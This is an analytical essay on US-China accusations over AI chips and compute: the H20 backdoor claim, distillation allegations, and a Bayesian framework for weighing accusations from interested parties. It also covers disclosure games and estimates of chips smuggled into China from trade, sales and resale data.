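The regulator could have presented proof fairly easily. It could have published a command that switches an H20 off, or a recording of the chip sending data to an unexplained address, and engineers in other countries could have repeated the test. Chinese laboratories had a huge number of H20s to test. Yet CPO Magazine noted at the time that no public evidence supported the accusation, and the regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding since. Governments sometimes conceal a discovery like this to exploit it, but Beijing would have gained less from secrecy because it had already announced its suspicion.

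### What happened to H20 sales

The summons did not ban anything. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the laws the regulator cited allowed company fines of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The main danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review, which officials had not mentioned when they issued the summons. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, seven weeks after it began. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of Micron.

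Chinese authorities discouraged buyers less formally. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that they had sent notices to various companies over the previous few weeks advising against using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Later that month, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop production related to the chip.

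Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the company recorded no H20 revenue from the country in the quarter that ended in July 2025, although some Chinese customers already had American licences. In the following quarter, H20 sales were about $50 million, less than 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

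Several things besides the backdoor allegation could have discouraged buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale would hold back Huawei, and according to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. Washington also planned to take a share of the sales revenue.

In September the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Customs officers then began strict checks on shipments of the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20. They later extended the checks to all advanced chips that breach American export controls, according to a Financial Times report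 summarised in Global Trade Magazine's *China Intensifies Checks on U.S. Chip Imports* (2025). A flaw found in the H20 would not explain measures this broad. A general distrust of American hardware might explain them, and so would a plan to reserve the market for Chinese suppliers, since smuggled chips compete with Huawei's just as lawful ones do. Both motives lead to the same orders, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from the bans alone.

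### The Commerce Ministry's statements of July and September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Commerce Ministry was mostly answering American accusations. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. The following week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. Bessent then threatened sanctions. Moonshot credited the model's performance to changes in its architecture, according to Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

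On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal backing and were a classic case of hegemonic behaviour in AI. It defended the companies by noting that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones and that some were among the best in the world. The short interval is weak evidence against copying, because the accused companies could allegedly redirect their requests to a new American model within a day. The models' quality is also weak evidence, since a developer can copy some skills and invent others.

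The ministry then countered that, "as we understand it", many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named no company or model. It cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, which shows that American firms use such models but not that they distil them. The ministry did not respond to the claims about GB300 servers or Thailand, the only parts of the American case that concerned AI compute. Those claims could have been answered with invoices or rental contracts.

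In its 9 September statement, the ministry responded to the joint advisory that three US security agencies had issued the day before. It again denied the charge and called the advisory proof that Washington was pursuing "a monopoly on computing power". It gave no figures to support this claim. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, though China has its own chipmakers. The ministry did not discuss the resellers and pooled accounts that the agencies had described.

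This time the ministry said that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, but it did not name the reports, which would have let readers verify the claim. Xinhua's English account for foreign readers, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits the reports and says only that some American enterprises had disclosed the practice. The ministry also complained that American AI companies impose broad geographic restrictions on their users, which anyone can check in the user agreements.

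The Fudan essay gives a better example than the ministry did. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outside developers noticed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5" in data returned by Cursor's service, and a Cursor co-founder then admitted that Composer 2 had started from Kimi. A colleague said the Chinese base accounted for about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2.

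But Cursor continued training a model whose weights Moonshot had published, which is different from using false accounts to collect a closed model's answers. The ministry itself said that Chinese open-source models were available to American companies. Its complaint of double standards is more convincing when applied to Alpaca and Vicuna, which the essay also mentions. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained these two models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models, and nobody in Washington treated that as a threat to national security. However, both were small academic projects, and the agencies are complaining about covert copying on an industrial scale.

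### Chips and summits as reasons for restraint

China still wants some of the chips its officials have warned about. In August 2026 it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. If Beijing had proof of a backdoor in the H20, it would be odd to admit the H200 without explanation. It may simply consider the risk tolerable for a video app but not for a ministry, as the notices of August 2025 also suggested.

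Chinese developers also depend on chips they rent abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping these rentals after Kimi K3 came out. A detailed Chinese argument about who controls which data centres would have drawn more attention to the rentals. This may be why the Commerce Ministry ignored the claim about Thailand, though it may also have had no good answer.

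Relations between the two leaders set another limit. According to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026), Trump was about to arrive in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit and a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching when BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026. The Commerce Ministry said the next day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and asked for consultation. It threatened unspecified countermeasures only if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi told Trump that relations had kept "a stable and positive trajectory", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

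The September statement, issued about two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, had the same structure. It combined a threat of countermeasures with an offer to discuss AI. In both cases Beijing objected strongly enough to satisfy audiences at home and in the developing world, without committing itself to act.

### Accusations under a compute agreement

If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI compute, China could accuse the United States of breaking the agreement. No such agreement exists today, so any account of the likely accusations depends on what an agreement would probably contain.

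If each side had to declare any training run above a set amount of compute, Beijing might accuse an American company of failing to declare one. The company could have split the work among several data centres, each too small to attract attention, or described the training as inference. It would not need to release the model, so outsiders might have no product to examine.

China would be even more tempted to make accusations about a classified cluster. The Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies run secret computers, so the allegation would sound plausible even without evidence. Washington would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese inspectors into such a site, even if it was well within the limits. Beijing could then present the refusal as concealment, and perhaps use it to justify a hidden cluster of its own. If Washington agreed to an inspection, China would learn something about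 a secret American facility. Either response would benefit China, so a false accusation would serve it almost as well as a true one. American officials would face the same temptation when making claims about Chinese military sites.

Disputes could also arise over American computers in other countries. On its November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company Humain planned to deploy up to 150,000 AI accelerators, and that Humain and Elon Musk's xAI were planning a 500-megawatt site. China might argue that capacity like this belongs in the American total. If the agreement didn't specify whether to count computers by location, owner or user, the two governments could accuse each other of cheating even if both were reporting honestly.

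China would find it harder than the United States to support its claims with chip data. Nvidia is an American company, and US authorities can obtain its records, as the House Select Committee on China did before its letter about DeepSeek. The November rule will give them more information, because data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

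Private researchers can also find evidence of exports in trade records. The American research organisation C4ADS (2026) used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It says the true volume is almost certainly larger.

Chinese regulators could demand documents about the H20 because Nvidia wanted to sell it in China. They have no comparable leverage over a chip that goes to a data centre in Texas. Most such chips do cross a border, since they are made in Taiwan, but import statistics show national totals, not which building each chip ends up in. Some production is also moving to the United States, where Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC celebrated their first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter reported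 in November 2026 show $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, including $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, but an analyst in Beijing would have to guess the mix of chips to convert that revenue into H100-equivalents.

China's analysts can also buy satellite images and read American planning applications, company filings and local newspapers, which reveal far more about new data centres than their Chinese equivalents do. Its spies may know more. These sources are more useful for locating large commercial sites than for learning what a company runs inside them, and they would be least useful for a classified cluster. Chinese accusations would therefore tend to be vaguer than American ones, even when sincere.

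The American advantage in counting China's chips covers only American chips, because a Huawei processor made and installed in China does not appear in Nvidia's sales records or in an export licence. By steering Chinese companies away from Nvidia's H20, Beijing also made China's future stock of chips harder for Washington to count, whether or not it intended to.

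## How much an accusation from an interested party should change beliefs

An accuser with a motive can still be right, as the official who made the Blackwell allegation against DeepSeek probably was, so such a claim deserves some weight, but not too much. A listener can work out how much in a few lines of arithmetic with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

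### Bayes' rule for an accusation

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. When evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The only property of the evidence that should affect a listener's belief is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, points out that a satellite photograph is not stronger evidence than a television report just because it is a photograph.

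For an accusation, the ratio depends on three probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the accuser would accuse regardless of the facts.
- *h* is the chance that a sincere accuser, who speaks only on evidence, detects a real violation.
- *f* is the chance that a sincere accuser raises a false alarm when there is no violation.

If the violation is real, the listener will hear an accusation either because the accuser would have made it anyway, with probability *m*, or because a sincere accuser detected it, with probability (1 − *m*)*h*. If there is no violation, the second part becomes (1 − *m*)*f*. So:

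likelihood ratio = [*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*] ÷ [*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*]

As *m* approaches 1, the top and bottom both approach 1, and so does the ratio, which means that an accusation that would have been made anyway is not evidence. The ratio also can't exceed 1/*m*, because the top is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than *m*.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese company is running a cluster of smuggled chips. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance the accuser would make the claim whether or not it was true, and that otherwise the accuser would make it 75% of the time if it was true and never if it was false. The chance of hearing the accusation is then 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The accusation raises the listener's odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

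A count of 100 such cases gives the same result. Twenty involve a real violation, and the accuser makes the charge in 18 of them. The other 80 involve no violation, but the accuser makes the charge in 48 of them. Of the 66 accusations, 18 are true, or 27%. The accuser stays silent in 34 cases, and only two of those involve a violation, so silence lowers the listener's belief in a violation to about 6%.

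Silence therefore changes belief much more than an accusation does, because it cuts the odds to a quarter, while an accusation raises them by only half. The ratio for silence is (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *f*). It does not include *m* because only a sincere accuser ever keeps quiet in this model. A higher *m* makes silence rarer but does not change how much it lowers the odds.

Better intelligence would not make the accusation much more convincing. Even if American intelligence detected every real violation, so that *h* was 1, the accusation would raise belief only to 29%, because the listener cannot distinguish well-informed accusations from those Washington would have made anyway. The same limit applies to a Chinese accusation about a secret American cluster.

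### When silence stops being reassuring

The accuser in this example keeps quiet only for lack of evidence, but a government may also keep quiet before a summit to avoid a dispute. Suppose an approaching summit gives any accuser, sincere or not, a 50% chance of holding back. In the same hundred cases, the listener now hears nothing in 11 of the 20 with a violation and 56 of the 80 without one. Silence then lowers the listener's belief that there was a violation from 20% to only about 16%. If the chance of holding back is 80%, silence lowers it to only about 19%.

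Governments have other reasons to withhold accusations. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international order, because it reveals how common they are and makes other states feel more threatened. In their study of nuclear non-proliferation, they argue that enforcers who understand these dangers publicise violations selectively. Washington has a similar reason to be selective, because its smuggling cases also expose gaps in its export controls.

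An accusation a government makes despite a summit may deserve more belief than usual. If the summit restrains sincere and opportunistic accusers equally, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.5. But opportunists, who would accuse regardless, may be easier to restrain because they can make the same charge a month later. If half of them hold back and sincere accusers don't, the ratio rises to 2 and belief to 33%. The ratio could instead fall if governments with real evidence prefer to raise it privately at the summit.

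### Adding an independent measurement

Now suppose that someone with no stake in the dispute takes a measurement that detects 80% of real violations and gives a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, which raises the odds of a violation from 0.375 after the accusation to 6, a probability of about 86%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 27% to about 7%.

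The accusation contributes very little to this. Without it, the positive result would have raised belief from 20% to 80%. It mainly helps investigators decide where to point their instruments. If an accuser with no summit to worry about had stayed silent, the same positive result would have brought the listener's belief to exactly 50%.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the measurement and the accusation are independent, given whether the accusation is true. If the accused is innocent, the false-alarm rate must be 5% whether or not anyone has made an accusation. This fails if the accuser and the measuring team rely on the same faulty shipping record, because the error that prompted the accusation would also produce the positive result.

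A measurement may not strengthen an accusation if the accuser supplies it. Suppose an accuser who would make the charge whether or not it was true can also produce a convincing false result whenever one is useful. An accusation backed by a positive result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, and belief rises to about 26%. That is slightly lower than for the accusation alone, because a sincere accuser's honest measurement sometimes fails to confirm a real violation, while an opportunist always has a confirming result.

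A state can also mislead without faking any readings. It could measure 20 sites, knowing that at most one is in violation, and publish only the alarms. If none is in violation, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one is, the chance of at least one alarm is about 92%. The likelihood ratio for a violation somewhere among the sites therefore falls from 16 to 1.4, so a listener needs to know how many sites the accuser measured.

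The rival's reaction isn't independent evidence. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis 2025) models a leader who wants support at home or from an ally for a conflict with a foreign rival. The leader sends the rival a provocation that requires no sacrifice, the rival mobilises, and the potential supporters take this as proof of hostile intent. Chinese countermeasures after an American accusation could mislead a third government in the same way, because Beijing would also be angry if the accusation were false.

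Good measurement may also change the probability a listener should start from. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. If reliable checks also deter most cheating, the starting probability might be 5% instead of 20%. The same positive result, without an accusation, would then raise that probability to only 46%, because the much more numerous innocent cases would produce most of the alarms. An alarm from a well-monitored country should lead to a second measurement before anyone imposes sanctions.

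### Biased senders

The figure of 0.6 for *m* was an assumption. Game theorists have instead asked what a biased speaker would choose to say, knowing that the audience will allow for the bias. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender who knows a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They prove that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

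Suppose the number of smuggled chips could be anything from 0 to 100,000, with every figure equally likely. The accuser wants the audience to believe a figure 5,000 above the truth, and dislikes missing that target in either direction. The accuser can then credibly say, at most, whether the number is below about 13,000, between about 13,000 and 47,000, or above about 47,000.

The boundaries between categories fall where the accuser has no reason to exaggerate. If the true number is 13,333, the boundary between the lowest and middle categories, the accuser wants the audience to believe 18,333. The audience's best guess is about 6,667 for the lowest category and 30,000 for the middle one. These are equally far from 18,333, so the accuser gains nothing by reporting the higher category. If the categories were much narrower, the accuser would keep reporting the next one up, and the audience would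 stop believing the reports. If the accuser wanted to add 25,000 or more, the audience could not believe any message.

This accuser still cares somewhat about the truth, and would not want the audience to believe 90,000 if the real number were 2,000. Other accusers only want the rival to look as guilty as possible. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, explains why such an accuser conveys nothing in Sobel and Crawford's setting. If two messages led to different responses, the accuser would always choose the one with the better response, so the audience would learn nothing. This corresponds to an *m* of 1. Barton also finds that when there are only two possibilities, such as guilty and innocent, even a slight aversion to lying can allow some communication.

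Rivals can sometimes inform each other with words alone. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Russia believed the message and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. The message was credible because it risked turning Russia against Germany, so Germany had little reason to bluff. An accusation about chips similarly gains some credibility if the accuser has good reason to expect it to wreck a trade deal the accuser wants.

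### Checkable evidence and the excuse of secrecy

The results are quite different when the audience can check what it hears. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples later. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, so the seller's best choice is to state the exact number.

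Milgrom proves the corresponding result for a salesman who can withhold data but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything relevant.

This reasoning is harsh on both sides of an accusation. If each side would publish any evidence that helped its case, then an accuser that publishes nothing has no proof, and an accused state that stays silent is guilty.

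But the argument works only if the audience knows what the speaker could have disclosed. Real audiences, unlike Milgrom's buyer, often can't detect when something is being withheld. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information even when revealing it would not harm their company. One of the reasons, as Jiang (2019) summarises it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, is that a sender who has no evidence cannot prove that they have none. Someone with unfavourable evidence can therefore pretend to have none, so senders no longer disclose everything.

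An intelligence agency that has photographs from inside a data centre may say no more than an agency that has nothing, so outsiders can mistake a well-supported accusation for an unsupported one. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but fear exposing their sources and methods. They suggest that international organisations could help by handling the intelligence confidentially.

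The agency could lose its source by publishing the photographs. Strictly speaking, that is a disclosure cost, which Dye set aside. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines Dye's model with an older model of costly disclosure by giving the sender a cost that the audience cannot see. The result is Dye's model if that cost is always either zero or infinite, and the older model if it is a fixed amount that everybody knows. Intelligence agencies seem to fall between the two, because outsiders know that sources are valuable but not how much an agency would lose from a particular disclosure.

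A lack of proof should therefore count more against an accusation when a sincere accuser could easily have published proof. If an accuser with real evidence could always publish it, an accusation without proof would leave the listener's belief at 20%. If the accuser could publish it 90% of the time, belief would rise to about 21%, and if only 30% of the time, to about 25%.

These figures apply differently to the two best-known allegations. The Chinese regulator had no obvious source to protect when it suggested that Nvidia's H20 might contain a backdoor, so its failure to publish a finding counts heavily against the charge. The American claim about Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia may have come from an agent or an intercepted message, so the lack of published proof counts less against it. But any accuser can claim to be protecting a source, even one that has none. Secrecy is a reason not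 to dismiss the claim, but it cannot raise belief above the 27% that the accusation alone supported.

Even when evidence is easy to check, a government may disclose only part of it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines audiences that have only a few possible responses, such as a policymaker choosing between two or three options. If a Malaysian ministry is deciding whether to suspend a data centre's licence, the operator only needs to reveal enough to keep the licence. It can leave out anything embarrassing, and an innocent operator may also withhold information to protect its customers.

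### Four questions to ask of any observable

The arithmetic and the disclosure results together suggest four questions for judging a chip count, a power reading, a log or any other measurable trace:

1. Who controls the evidence?
2. What would it cost to fake?
3. How well does it separate guilt from innocence?
4. Can an innocent state use it to clear itself?

Who controls the evidence matters because an accused state would try to make a guilty site look clean, while an accuser would try to make an innocent one look guilty. If the accused state succeeds half the time, the measurement detects 40% of violations instead of 80%. A positive result after the accusation still raises belief from 27% to 75%, but a negative one lowers it only to 19%. If the accuser plants evidence that raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, a positive result raises belief to only 60%, while a negative one still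 lowers it to about 9%. A listener can therefore put more trust in a result that hurts the side that controlled the evidence.

For evidence to be persuasive, faking it must also be hard relative to what the faker would gain. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that communication comes arbitrarily close to cheap talk as the disincentive to misreport shrinks toward zero. A signed document is no better evidence than a press statement if someone can forge the signature in an afternoon. Faking can also become easier over time. The test that found traces of Blackwell chips in published model weights worked partly because developers did not expect it. A developer who knows about the test can generate the starting numbers on an older chip at almost no expense.

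A precise measurement can still be weak evidence, because its value depends on the accusation it is used to test. An inspector could count the H800 chips in a Shanghai data centre perfectly and, without dated invoices, learn almost nothing about whether they were smuggled. The count would be about as likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same count would be excellent evidence about compliance with a treaty that capped the number of chips.

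Some tests can prove guilt but do little to establish innocence. If a search for chip backdoors found 10% of those that exist and never gave a false alarm, a discovery would be conclusive. A clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 27% to 25%, so Nvidia could pass the test repeatedly and still be under suspicion. Repeating it would help only if each search looked somewhere new. To clear itself, an innocent state needs a test that guilty states would usually fail and that it can safely take. If the test would expose military secrets, an innocent state may refuse it too, so refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

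### Disagreement over the accuser's motives

The main objection to this method is that nobody can observe *m*. American officials would put their own government's *m* close to 0 and Beijing's close to 1, and Chinese officials would do the reverse. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, and someone who has already chosen a conclusion can choose an *m* that supports it.

An accuser's past behaviour gives some indication of its *m*. With the other numbers from the example, an accuser whose *m* is 0.6 would make an accusation in 66% of comparable cases. If it did so in only 30%, its *m* would be about 0.18, and its next accusation would raise belief from 20% to 53%. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable, and outsiders rarely learn when an intelligence agency has looked into a company and decided to say nothing.

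Giving a whole country one value of *m* also makes little sense, because *m* should be the chance that a particular accuser would make a particular accusation, in that much detail, without good evidence. An anonymous remark to a reporter should get a higher *m* than a signed advisory with names and dates, because a government would be less willing to publish the advisory without such evidence.

Even an opportunist may prefer accusations that are true. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models witnesses who know what happened but also have private motives to accuse someone. They sometimes accuse an innocent person, but they need less motive to accuse a guilty one. The formula above leaves this out because it uses the same *m* whether or not the violation is real. If fear of exposure halved the chance of a groundless accusation to 0.3, while *m* stayed at 0.6 for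 a real violation, the likelihood ratio would double to 3 and belief would rise to 43%.

The table shows how the conclusions change with *m* when the other numbers stay the same.

| *m* | After the accusation alone | After a positive measurement as well | After a negative measurement instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 97% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 89% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 86% | 7% |
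| 0.8 | 23% | 83% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 80% | 5% |

The values for small *m* are somewhat too high because the calculation leaves out mistakes by sincere accusers. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 66% in the top row falls to 57%. At an *m* of 0.6, the same change lowers the figure by less than one percentage point.

Based on the accusation alone, a government that trusts the accuser thinks the charge is probably true, while one that does not thinks it is probably false, so the two would struggle to agree on sanctions. After a positive measurement, both put the probability at 80% or more. After a negative one, they have more room to disagree, because the government that trusts the accuser still puts the probability at 29%, which is a serious suspicion, while the other puts it at 5%. The first government has reason to think that the measurement missed something, and would want a second one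 that detects more than 80% of violations.

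## Estimating chip stocks from sales, trade and resale data

It is possible to estimate how many chips a country has without entering its suspected data centres. Before chips reach a building, they are usually recorded in company accounts and customs data, and sometimes in online marketplace listings. A few also end up in court papers. These records vary greatly in quality, and those for smuggled chips are the worst.

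### Sales, customs and resale records

The most reliable method starts from the maker's accounts:

chips sold = revenue from a chip type ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom says how much came from each type of chip. Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls, then divides each chip's revenue by its price as given in press and analyst reports. For example, H20 revenue was over $12 billion in 2024, which at about $12,000 a chip comes to roughly a million chips. In late 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model had produced 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low.

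Customs records show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of domestic production, and puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Customs records are less reliable for smuggled chips because smugglers often lie on the forms.

Resale listings show some of the chips that customs officers miss. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that sellers who mentioned their stock averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for individual cards. That implies about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.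 Listings cost almost nothing to post, and two brokers can advertise the same chips.

The remaining method is to add up the known smuggling cases and scale the total up for those that nobody noticed.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses known smuggling cases and the resale market to estimate, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

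The first type of evidence is allegations that chips were diverted from the lawful supply chain, which Epoch AI collected from indictments and investigative journalism. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of the H100-equivalents come from two cases, one involving servers from the American maker Supermicro (141,000) and the other involving chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000).

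Epoch AI then discounts the doubtful cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It takes reporting in general to be about 80% accurate, and assumes that journalists and investigators detect about 25% of all smuggling. So:

smuggled chips ≈ discounted allegations × 0.80 ÷ 0.25

A hand calculation comes close to the result of the simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number. Taking the midpoint for the two big cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and the formula then gives about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's result for this stream is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range therefore comes from the guess about detection.

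Epoch AI bases that guess on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes the earlier shipments. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. At 60%, the hand calculation yields about 250,000.

For the second stream, Epoch AI estimates grey-market sales inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a broker. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors selling 204 to 12,000 chips each. Values near the middle, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips, or nearly 150,000 with the allowance. The simulation can produce much higher totals because a few very large vendors would add many chips. The ranges for 2025 are even wider, partly because the Financial Times reported that one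 reseller sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. For the two years combined, the estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two streams should measure the same thing. Epoch AI averages them, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Several brokers appear in both streams, and some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme, so the uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

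The result also depends heavily on individual cases. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Removing that case from the hand calculation lowers the result from 610,000 to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, and outsiders don't know how many of those chips are already included in the calculation. Similarly, in ChinaTalk's model, the Supermicro news alone raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

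### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is not directly comparable, because it also covers 2025 and is measured in H100 equivalents, while CNAS counted chips regardless of speed. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

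For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips, and it gives CNAS's median as 136,000. The difference is small compared with CNAS's range of 17,000 to 772,000. In H100-equivalents the gap is larger, 159,000 against 103,000, because CNAS assumed that more of the chips were old A100s.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large lots directly from server makers and re-export some of them. Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor numbers for its resale stream, and ChinaTalk built its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on CNAS's 2024 figure. The three results agree fairly well, but Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's are closer to revisions of CNAS's estimate than to independent ones.

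### How accusations get into the estimates

These models scale up allegations, along with any bias in them. With Epoch AI's central values, every 10,000 chips alleged in an indictment or newspaper add about 32,000 to the estimate, before any discount for that case. An official who leaks a weak case to a reporter can therefore raise the estimate, then cite it as independent support for the original claim. There is no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately.

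Honest enforcement can also distort the figures. If American investigators doubled their efforts and caught 50% of smuggling instead of 25%, known cases would double even if smuggling had not changed. An estimate that still assumed 25% would double too. CNAS wants more enforcement, and in the same paper it asks Congress to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. That interest is a reason to examine its assumptions, which is easy because CNAS published the model's code.

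Neither model can balance the American court cases with Chinese ones, because selling these chips is not illegal in China. Chinese procurement records provide some evidence. C4ADS found records of universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, enough to fill seven servers, between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases are much better documented than most smuggling allegations.

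### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

When one country exports goods to another, both record the trade, and a large mismatch can reveal smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares these records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be roughly 100,000 chips, just over a fifth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by all routes in those two years.

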